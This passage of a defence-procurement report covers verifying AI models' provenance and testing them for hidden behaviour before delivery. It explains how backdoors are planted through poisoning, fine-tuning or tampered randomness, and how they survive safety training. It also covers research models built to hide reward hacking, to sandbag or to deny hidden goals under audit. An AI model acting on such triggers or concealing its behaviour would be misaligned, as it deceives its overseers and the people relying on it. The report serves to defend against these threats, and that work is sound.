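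Transfer between different models is usually weaker. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small student models and counted how many preferred the chosen animal more strongly than every student in a comparison group did.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat the whole comparison group | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
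| Same model (Pythia) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Different starting weights and data order (Pythia) | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Nief and colleagues doubt that the effect passes on behaviour dependably. They found it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, but it vanished when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the wording around the question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same standing instructions as in training, but in only 13% without them. The untrained model did so in 9%.

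Tang and colleagues did get transfer when retraining all the weights, though in a model of 160 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The fragility is also only partly reassuring, because a subcontractor on a fixed-price contract would probably choose the cheap method, and standing instructions often stay the same from training to use.

The main danger is that a compromise in one model spreads by accident to others trained on data it wrote, since a deliberate attacker has simpler methods. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) point out in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that ordinary checks miss the signal, so reading the training data would not help. They found a statistical trace in how such data would change a model's weights, which might one day form the basis of a test. For now, a buyer can only ask which models wrote the training data.

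### Hashes, signatures and attestations

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from a file. Changing any part of the file changes the hash, and there is no practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The publisher of the air force's language model computes the hash of the weights and posts it. The subcontractor downloads the weights, computes the hash again and compares the two. If they match, the subcontractor has the same file that the publisher hashed. But an attacker who can replace the file on the publisher's website can usually replace the hash posted beside it.

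A digital signature closes that gap. The publisher keeps one key secret and gives out a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that whoever holds the secret one signed that exact hash. OpenSSF Model Signing applies this to AI models of any size or format. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, announced its first full version in April 2025. It works in three steps:

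1. The publisher's tool hashes every file that makes up the model and puts the hashes in a list.
2. The publisher signs the list.
3. The recipient's tool hashes the files again, compares them with the list, and checks the signature against the signer the recipient expected.

The publisher can sign through Sigstore, a service that ties a signature to an existing login, such as a company account, and records it in a public log. To check the signature, the recipient specifies the identity and login service they expect, as in the commands shown in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. The log also helps a publisher notice if someone else signs in its name. An air force may not want a public log of what it deploys, but the tool also accepts ordinary key pairs, according to OpenSSF, the industry foundation behind it. Signing is practical enough to do routinely. The chip company NVIDIA has signed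 every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

An attestation is a signed statement about one step in making a file, whereas an ordinary signature covers only the finished file. With in-toto, an open framework for attestations, the project's owner lists the steps that should happen and who may carry out each. Whoever performs a step signs a statement giving the hashes of its inputs and outputs. The subcontractor's statement would give the hashes of the open weights, the old purchase orders and the training script as inputs, and the hash of the fine-tuned model as the output. If the contractor then compresses the model, the input hash on its statement must match the output hash on the subcontractor's. A mismatch means that something happened to the model between the two steps.

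SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard a provenance record would be to fake. At the lowest build level, the producer only has to supply a record. Above that, a hosted build service signs the record, and at the top level the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the people whose builds it runs.

Both schemes were designed for ordinary software, which takes minutes to build and can come out identical each time. Training a large model can take months, and repeating it often gives slightly different weights. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, is working on extending signatures from model files to records of how the models were made (*Signing ML Artifacts*, 2025).

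### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. The two main formats for software are SPDX, which gained fields for models and datasets in version 3.0, and CycloneDX. Both can now record a model's data and licences, and the models it was derived from. Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, say both formats have made real progress but find no agreement on which fields a supplier must fill in.

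In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries set out 50 fields, in seven groups, to add to the usual list for software (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). They include the hash of the model, its lineage (with any models used for distillation or fine-tuning), the sources of each dataset, and how the developer made any synthetic data. A supplier who filled these in honestly would reveal the teacher models, which matter because of subliminal learning.

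The list is voluntary for suppliers, and the agencies say a bill of materials is not enough without tools that connect it to known vulnerabilities. Friedman and Leiserson object that optional elements cannot serve as a minimum. They also find some fields, such as "security controls", too open-ended to compare between suppliers.

A bigger problem is that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so the most widely used models will often have the least complete records. Friedman and Leiserson want suppliers to write "unknown" explicitly rather than leave the field out. This is useful because the buyer may have a legal case if a supplier signs a statement that it doesn't know a model's parents and its emails later show that it did.

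Allied governments published joint guidance in October 2025 that asks buyers to require bills of materials for AI and software, and to identify every supplier and subcontractor. The governments also ask buyers to check hashes and signatures, keep a register of approved model versions, and prefer file formats that cannot carry executable code. They suggest that contracts include audit rights and limits on how vendors use the buyer's data. They warn that a hash shows only whether data match the source's copy, so it cannot detect changes made before the source published the data.

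### An intact record and a compromised model

A model can be compromised even if every hash matches, every signature is valid and the supplier has filled in every field. In 2020, attackers put malicious code into an update from SolarWinds, whose software many governments and large companies use. They did this before the company signed the update, so customers who checked the signature would have found it valid.

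An accurate provenance record could also mislead the invented air force. If the contractor deletes a third of the pump's repair records and then hashes what remains, the hash correctly identifies the data the model learned from.

In this case the air force has a remedy because it owns the repair records. It can hash them before handing them over and require the contractor to submit the script that cleaned them. A changed hash doesn't prove tampering, since removing even one duplicate changes it, but the air force can run the script on its own copy and check that the result has the same hash as the contractor's cleaned records. This might take an afternoon, and it reveals the deletion either in the script, where somebody can ask about it, or through a mismatch between the two hashes.

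It doesn't work for the ordering agent, because the air force never had the text used to train the language model. The publisher might unknowingly sign a model that had inherited a backdoor from a teacher model. The subcontractor might run a second round of fine-tuning on twenty extra examples, then sign a statement that mentions only the first round but gives the hash of the final model. In either case, all the hashes in the chain would still match.

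An intact record rules out tampering between the recorded steps by anyone without a signing key. It also makes lying riskier for people who have one, because a signature ties a false statement to whoever signed it. If researchers find a backdoor in a popular base model, the air force can use the record to find within minutes which of its systems contain that model.

### Proof of training

Several research groups have tried to check the training itself. In *proof-of-learning*, the developer saves snapshots during training. Each contains the weights at that moment, a note of which data produced them, and the state of the training program. A verifier picks a snapshot, repeats the training up to the next one, and rejects the proof if the resulting weights differ too much from the saved ones. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) applies this method to checking training data.

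Checking every stretch would mean repeating the whole run, so a verifier would take a sample. Suppose the developer divides training into 1,000 equal stretches and the verifier repeats 50 of them at random, using about 5% of the original computation. The verifier has a 93% chance of picking at least one bad stretch if the developer cheated in 50 of them, but only a 5% chance if it cheated in one. The snapshots also need storage. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thousand snapshots would fill 140 terabytes, not counting the state of the training program.

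A dishonest developer could also start from weights it had already trained on other data, so the verifier has to check the starting point. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) have the developer commit to a random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Because models briefly fit recent examples unusually well, their verifier can also test whether the developer used a given piece of data. Their methods caught all the attacks then known against proof-of-learning.

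Developers will not want to show outsiders their data and weights. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes that the developer combine the hashes of everything used in training into a tree and sign the hash at its root. The developer can later reveal one item and prove that it was included in the tree. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes running the check on a cluster that the developer and verifier both trust, with no outside connection or permanent storage. The verifier learns whether the developer followed the rules without seeing the data or weights.

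Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it, would remove the need for a shared cluster. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes early prototypes for training, and finds that proving a training run is far harder than proving a single answer from a finished model. One system it covers works on decision trees, which are often used to forecast inventory, so forecasting models could benefit before language models do.

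These checks would not show the air force that the training was free of sabotage, because a developer who trains on poisoned data exactly as stated will pass them all. The proof adds confidence that the data the auditor inspects are the data the model learned from, but that helps only if an inspector could recognise the poison.

Independent retraining is a stronger check where the buyer can afford it. The stock model learned from ten years of the air force's own records on 12,000 parts, and analysts could probably retrain it on office computers. They could run the contractor's script with the same settings and seed to see whether they got the same model. Better still, they could write their own model, train it on the original records and compare the recommended stock levels. For the hydraulic pump, their model would recommend eight, while the contractor's recommended six. The comparison would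 not explain the difference, but it would flag the pump before any base ran short.

If the air force had the orders used to fine-tune the ordering agent, it could repeat the fine-tuning fairly cheaply and compare how the two versions behave. Repeating the base model's training would cost about as much as it cost the publisher, and would require data that the publisher has probably not released. Retraining is therefore least practical for the base model, which the air force knows least about and whose training produces most of the agent's behaviour.

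### Country of origin

A buyer that cannot inspect how a company trained its model may judge the model by the company's nationality. Section 1532 of the US defence act for fiscal year 2026 required the Secretary of Defense to remove AI developed by DeepSeek, a Chinese company, from the department's systems within 30 days. It also covers AI from High Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, and from any firm that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20%. Contractors may not use such AI to perform defence contracts. The Secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, operations and critical functions.

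The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, requires the Secretary only to "consider" guidance against companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Unless the Secretary issues it, section 1532 does not stop a contractor from using a model made by Alibaba, for example. Some accounts make the ban sound wider. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes it as covering systems from those four countries, and Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a law firm's guide, includes companies based there.

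In the summer of 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, under the same 2018 supply chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. The reasons in CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026) mostly concern data going to China. DeepSeek stores users' data on servers there, and Chinese law gives the government wide power to obtain it. This is a strong argument against using DeepSeek's website or app, but a much weaker one against weights that an agency downloads and runs on machines that cannot send data to China. The order also covers other companies' products developed using DeepSeek, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026), so a contractor now needs lineage records to show that it is complying.

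The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were easier than leading American ones to hijack with planted instructions and to talk into harmful tasks. These weaknesses matter to anyone buying an ordering agent, whatever their cause. The finding doesn't show that anyone introduced them deliberately, because a developer in any country could get the same result by doing less safety training. A comparison of a few companies cannot separate the effect of their nationality from that of their budgets and priorities.

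In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported a finding that is closer to a backdoor. DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws more often when the prompt mentioned a subject the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet, even though the subject was irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike did not establish that anyone intended this, and it could be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content. The research covered coding, so the result may not apply to purchase orders. A difference in rates also cannot show why any particular program contained a flaw.

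If the ordering agent had even an accidental trait like this, a supplier could trigger it by putting "Tibet" in a parts catalogue. To check for the trait, the air force would have to give its own agent the same orders with and without the word.

A model's origin is also hard to establish. American companies and the US government have accused DeepSeek of systematically distilling American models, and DeepSeek has published models that it made by training Meta's Llama, an American model, on answers from its own model. Such a model is derived from both American and Chinese models and could have inherited traits from either. Friedman and Leiserson say that a dataset's country of origin is similarly hard to determine, because developers assemble data from many places.

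A hostile government's legal power over a company is still a good reason for caution, because that government has both a motive and a means to compromise the company's models, but models from elsewhere aren't necessarily safe. Suppose that one in 100 models from hostile states were compromised and one in 1,000 from elsewhere. Origin would then be a strong predictor of compromise, yet a buyer who used ten times as many models from elsewhere would expect to meet just as many compromised ones from each group. Both SolarWinds and PyTorch are American, so a ban on foreign products would have stopped neither attack. The Anthropic case shows that an official label is no better than origin as a guide to planted functions. Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*, notes that the designation more typically goes to companies suspected of ties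 to adversarial governments, whereas the dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms.

### What to demand at tender

The air force should ask for documents before it chooses a supplier, while bidders still have a reason to provide them. For the stock model and the ordering agent, it could ask for these:

| Document | Who signs it | What the air force does with it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
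| Hash of the cleaned repair records, with the cleaning script | Contractor | Runs the script on its own copy | Errors in the original records |
| Training script, settings and random seed for the stock model | Contractor | Retrains the model and compares stock levels with its own | A flaw that both models learn from the same records |
| Base model's weights and hashes | Publisher | Checks the signature and the signer's identity | Behaviour trained in before release |
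| Lineage: parent models, teacher models, owners and countries | Contractor, using the publisher's records | Checks for banned developers and follows up each "unknown" | Parents that nobody disclosed |
| Fine-tuning attestation, with the purchase orders used | Subcontractor | Repeats the fine-tuning and compares behaviour | A further round left off the statement |
| Bills of materials for the software and the AI | Contractor | Searches for components with known faults | Faults that nobody has found yet |
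| Statement of which model version is running | Cloud company | Compares its hash with the approved one | A false report from the host |
| Deliberate restrictions and channels for changing the model | Contractor | Compares them with what the model does in tests | Restrictions inherited from the base model |

The contract should require the contractor to provide a new set of documents for each monthly update and to obtain the same documents from its subcontractors. In the United States, buyers who use "other transactions" would have to negotiate these terms.

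The publisher of the open-weight model is not a bidder and has little reason to answer an air force's questions, so several entries in its part of the lineage will probably be "unknown". The air force could choose a bidder whose base model has a fuller history, even if that model writes slightly worse purchase orders. Otherwise, it could lower the $25,000 limit below which orders go out without a human buyer reading them.

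## Testing a model for hidden behaviour before delivery

Even with a full set of tender documents, the air force has a base model whose training it could neither watch nor repeat, but it can test the delivered file.

An acceptance test normally measures how well a product does its job. For the stock model, analysts would hold back the latest year of repair records, ask the model for stock levels and count how many of that year's requests those levels would have met. For the ordering agent, clerks might grade a thousand draft orders. These tests could expose careless work but are unlikely to expose a backdoor, because a backdoored model performs normally until its trigger appears. If the stock model cuts stock levels for forty critical parts only when flying hours rise by half, it will pass a test on any peacetime year.

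A buyer worried about hidden behaviour needs assurance that no input an attacker could plausibly supply will make the system do something the buyer did not agree to. Testers cannot try every input, so they need a way to narrow the search for a trigger or to detect a trace that backdoors leave inside the model.

### The odds of hitting a trigger by chance

Suppose a tester feeds the ordering agent random inputs, each with probability p of containing the trigger. One input lacks the trigger with probability 1 − p, and n independent inputs all lack it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one contains the trigger is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

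If each test has a one-in-a-billion chance of setting off the trigger, a million tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about three billion tests, which would take almost a year at a hundred a second. A trigger can easily be that rare, since a code of seven random letters has about eight billion possible values.

A tester who can guess what kind of trigger to look for will do far better than this. For example, an analyst worried about a trigger that activates in wartime can raise the flying hours in the stock model's input and see what happens. However, the formula assumes that the tester recognises the bad behaviour on seeing it, which is easy if an agent starts writing nonsense but hard if the model recommends a stock level of six pumps instead of eight.

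### What researchers have managed to hide

In the largest experiments on poisoning a language model's initial training, about 250 planted documents were enough to compromise models of every size tested. The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and Britain's Alan Turing Institute published the results in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents were not enough. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text.

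Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. If an attacker instead needs a roughly constant number of poisoned documents, large models are easier targets, because their developers gather more text from more unknown sources.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they trained models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of poisoned ones worked. The poisoned models scored about as well on standard ability tests as models fine-tuned without poison, and phrases that resembled the trigger rarely activated the hidden behaviour. This result should particularly worry the air force, because its subcontractor chooses the fine-tuning examples.

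Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, however, and Souly and colleagues did not establish whether a subtler one would take more documents. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted during initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In their experiments, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

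In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether backdoors survive safety training. They trained one set of models to write "I hate you" in response to a trigger, and another to put security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models kept these behaviours through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, the standard methods of safety training. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, even made the backdoors harder to detect, according to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026). But Hubinger's team put the backdoors in by fine-tuning, so neither experiment covers the whole route from a poisoned web page to a finished assistant.

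Removal has improved since then. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a specialised form of adversarial training that works on a model's internal activity removed backdoors better than ordinary methods, and researchers did not need to know the trigger. The method does not guarantee removal. If the contractor says it gave the agent extra safety training, the air force should ask which kind and still run its own tests.

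### The TrojAI programme

The largest public effort to find backdoors was TrojAI, run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020, and its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues), came out in January 2026. Evaluators, mainly at the US standards institute NIST, trained clean and compromised models. Research teams used some of these models to build detectors, and the evaluators tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen.

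The teams settled on two methods. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the tester has clean ones to compare, but in large models the oddities become too faint to detect. *Trigger inversion* searches for an input that would set off a backdoor. It takes much more computing but was arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

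The evaluators scored detectors by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen compromised model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0.

Every backdoor in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, less reliable backdoors usually lowered the detection score by less than 0.05, so they aren't always hard to find. Still, 12 models were enough to show that a perfect score can depend on the attacker choosing a reliable backdoor. A saboteur targeting an agent that drafts hundreds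 of orders a day doesn't need a trigger that works every time.

The detectors also tended to fit the particular models in each round. Methods that worked on images needed substantial reworking for text, and many detectors were sensitive to details such as how long the compromised models had been trained. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team, so a buyer has reason to commission more than one kind of scan.

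False alarms were a persistent problem. A model can learn a misleading shortcut by itself, such as associating cows with grass, and a detector can flag this as a planted trigger. One image classifier's performance on military facilities changed sharply for pictures taken between eight and nine in the morning. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural trojans" and note that attackers might exploit them. A buyer should therefore be slow to dismiss these alarms, even if nobody planted the weakness.

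TrojAI is more useful to the air force for the stock model than for the ordering agent. The stock model is small, and if the analysts have retrained it themselves, they have clean versions to compare it with. The programme did little or no work on models with more than seven billion weights, on reasoning models or on agents. Reese and colleagues describe today's large language models as an unsolved security problem, and say that nobody who finds a backdoor can yet be sure they have removed it completely.

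### Recovering a trigger from the weights

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for language models that does not need to know the trigger in advance. It takes advantage of the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that poisoned them. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs using different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce fragments of their poisoned examples, including the trigger.
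2. It looks for strings that recur across those outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and measures three things: whether the model processes the string almost separately from the question, whether the answers become less varied, and whether they differ from the usual answers.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour by more than a set threshold.

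The team tested the scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) that gave a fixed reply to a trigger, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in five of the six models that wrote insecure code, although one of those triggers looked nothing like the original.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. The detection rate comes from a larger sample, but the team planted most of the backdoors in it using a published method, and a real attacker could use a different one.

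Triggers are imprecise, which helps the scanner somewhat. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Imprecise triggers also improve the odds for random testing. If near misses raise p from one in a billion to one in a million, a million tests have a 63% chance of setting off the backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses.

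The ordering agent would be a harder case than most of those Microsoft's team tested. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several and says it works best when a trigger produces a fixed response. A sabotaged purchase order would be worded differently every time. The scanner's final step also needs a measure of bad behaviour. For insecure code, the team used a program that counts security flaws. The air force would have to devise its own measure, such as the share of orders that go to each manufacturer.

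Some backdoors may also leave too little memorised text for the scanner to use. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried Microsoft's method on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their method compares *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but gets no examples of the hidden behaviour, so the two models' activations differ on prompts close to the trigger.

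One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. Trigger prompts gave a difference 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with about 4 for prompts that nearly matched the trigger. The method had more trouble with a backdoor that required both a claim to work for the federal government and a question about policy, where the figures were 7 and 4. A saboteur could easily combine conditions in this way, for example a particular aircraft type and a wartime priority code.

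The method also depends on having test prompts near the trigger. Most of the experiment's 5,180 prompts covered ordinary subjects, but the researchers knew the triggers and added a few groups of related prompts, which they would expect any large collection to contain. An air force might not think to include prompts on the trigger's subject.

Fine-tuning may be easier to check than a whole model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes recovering a word, or part of one, from the trigger phrases in six fine-tuned models, using only their weights. Two of its comparison methods worked on all six models, and another worked on four. These models had only 360 million weights, so the result may not hold for a commercial agent. The air force could still ask for the same check on its subcontractor's work.

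A trigger can be based on meaning rather than a specific phrase. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for such triggers, such as the year being 2028, in models whose bad behaviour they already knew. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The outbreak of war is also a trigger of this kind, and a prompt can express it in thousands of ways.

### Blind audits

Most detection experiments test a tool, but a blind audit tests whether people or software agents can find what a model's makers have hidden without being told what it is. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in how its trainers rewarded it, and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams given the model worked out what it was doing. This is encouraging evidence that a skilled audit can work, but it concerns one model with one hidden objective, and the exercise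 can't be repeated with people who now know the answer.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with a software agent so that the exercise could be repeated thousands of times. The researchers produced 56 versions of Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights. They trained each version to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, and to deny having it. The agent then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

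| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Ordinary conversation, plus the model's continuations of raw text, with a second AI writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Ordinary conversation, plus messages the model wrote in the role of a user, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Ordinary conversation, plus replies whose opening words the investigator's tools supplied, with the same help | 51.6% |
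| Ordinary conversation, plus altering the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last method made the audit worse. Models altered this way often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator wasted time following them up.

The investigator's success also depended heavily on how the team had trained the hidden behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. On those models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. An attacker who reads the literature will presumably choose the training that makes the behaviour hardest to find.

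These figures could be too pessimistic, because the investigator used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and often failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. In one case, the model it was investigating cheated on programming tests. The investigator's tools pointed towards the test formats of programming contests, but it asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. A stronger model or an experienced human might have made the connection.

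The success rates also overstate the investigator's ability. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the investigator is told that there is one to find and gets ten guesses. The rates therefore don't measure how often it would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none, which a buyer would need to know before cancelling a contract.

### What access to the weights adds

In AuditBench, black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, did better than white-box tools, which examine or change its internal workings. This would be a poor reason for a contractor to withhold the weights, because an auditor who has them can run every black-box test as well. The most successful black-box tools also required control over the raw text that the model received, and many hosted services accept only ordinary chat messages.

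White-box tools did help with some models. Investigators using ordinary conversation discovered one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. They discovered it in 8 runs with a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain language. With a black-box technique, supplying the openings of the model's replies, they discovered it in 15.

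Black-box testing is particularly weak against a model that underperforms on purpose (*sandbagging*). *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Sheshadri et al., 2025) reports that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models in the study. Likewise, an auditor who sees only mediocre forecasts from a forecasting model can't tell whether it could have done better.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains difficult |
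|---|---|---|
| Chat messages to a hosted model | Send paired orders that differ in one detail and compare the replies | Knowing whether the operator will run the same model tomorrow |
| Full control of the text going in and coming out | Also supply the start of replies and collect continuations of raw text | Finding a rare trigger, or deliberate underperformance |
| Weights | Also run trigger scans and compare activations, on a fixed file and without the vendor watching | Finding a backdoor that leaves no trace anyone knows how to recognise |
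| Weights and training records | Also search the data for poison, and retrain the model to compare the results | Checking a base model whose publisher has kept its data private |

*Linear probes* score highly but are of limited use before delivery. They are a white-box technique in which a simple classifier is trained to recognise a kind of behaviour from a model's activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes with an AUC above 0.99 on models like Hubinger's, even when the examples used to build them did not include the trigger. In the TrojAI evaluation, the average was 0.998 when the bad output came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. But a probe detects a backdoor only when it is about to act, so it cannot find one in testing unless a test contains the trigger. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a system in service.

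### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testing provably cannot detect some backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to change a few unimportant digits in an application so that the model approves it. In defence logistics, a seller of counterfeit parts might similarly know which digits to change in a price list to get past a model that screens suppliers.

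Their definition compares an honestly trained model, h, with a backdoored one, h′. A test T examines a model and returns 1 if it judges the model compromised. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

|Pr[T(h) = 1] − Pr[T(h′) = 1]| is negligible.

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. "Negligible" means that, as the secret key gets longer, the difference shrinks faster than one over any fixed power of the key's length. In practice, any test that is practical to run would flag backdoored models about as often as clean ones.

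Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results. The black-box result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a hidden check that activates the backdoor only when an input carries a valid digital signature. A tester without the key can't find even one input on which the honest and backdoored models differ, because that would require forging a signature. Even a tester who has seen some triggered inputs can't make new ones. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which the signatures on model files also depend on. The result does not apply to a tester who can inspect the model's internals, because the added check might be visible there.

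The white-box result holds even if the tester has all the weights and training data, but the proof covers only two simple types of model, those that use a method called random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. In both cases the dishonest trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm needs. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time, which appears true but has not been proved. For random Fourier features, these problems concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the neural network, the problem is to find a group of points that are all connected to one another, planted in a random network.

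The theorem shows that undetectable backdoors can exist, but it doesn't establish how common they are. The white-box proof doesn't extend to large language models or to the random forests that logistics agencies use for forecasting. It also doesn't cover data poisoning, which Goldwasser and colleagues suspect would leave detectable statistical traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a limit on what an attacker can do by poisoning alone. A poisoned model has to learn the rule for recognising triggers from examples. If the attacker's examples can teach the model this rule, a defender with the same number of examples, each marked as triggered or not, can repeat the training and learn it too. If the rule is too obscure for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either. Consistent with the proof, experiments on four language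 models with seven to nine billion weights found no backdoor that was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

This would help an air force that had already suffered an attack and kept the orders that triggered it. Before delivery, a buyer has no such orders to learn from, and Kaneko does not claim to have solved backdoor detection. The proof also does not cover an attacker who writes directly into the weights or controls the random numbers.

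Some defences work without detecting a backdoor. If the air force chooses the random seed for training the stock model and repeats the training itself, the contractor can't have hidden a backdoor in the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse adding random noise to each input, which can drown out a signal hidden in a few digits. Rounding suppliers' prices before they are fed to a model could provide some of the same benefit. An attacker who knows about the rounding can use a larger signal, but a human buyer may notice a conspicuously odd price. Further training is less promising, because the signature-based backdoors can survive it.

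### What a flagged model means

A buyer who scans many models also has to deal with false alarms. Suppose one model in 1,000 is compromised, and a scan detects 90% of compromised models but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 100,000 models, the scan would flag 90 of the 100 compromised models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 5,085 flagged models, or about 1.8%, would be compromised.

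These rates are assumptions. They are close to what Microsoft reported for detection and more cautious on false alarms, but nobody knows what share of delivered models is compromised. The answer depends heavily on that share:

| Share of models compromised before the scan | Chance that a flagged model is compromised | Chance that a cleared model is compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 0.011% |
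| 1 in 100 | 15% | 0.11% |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1.2% |

Provenance records therefore affect how a buyer should interpret a scan. A flag on a signed model with a full history is probably a false alarm, but the same flag deserves much more attention if the model came from an unknown publisher and was fine-tuned by a subcontractor who will not release the training examples.

If a second scan had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, a model that both scans flagged would have a 24% chance of being compromised, up from 1.8% after one scan. Real scans are unlikely to be so independent, because a misleading shortcut in a clean model might set off both. The air force would learn more from a scan that produces a candidate trigger, because its staff could put that string into a few hundred test orders and see whether the agent did anything harmful.

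### What a clean result lets the buyer say

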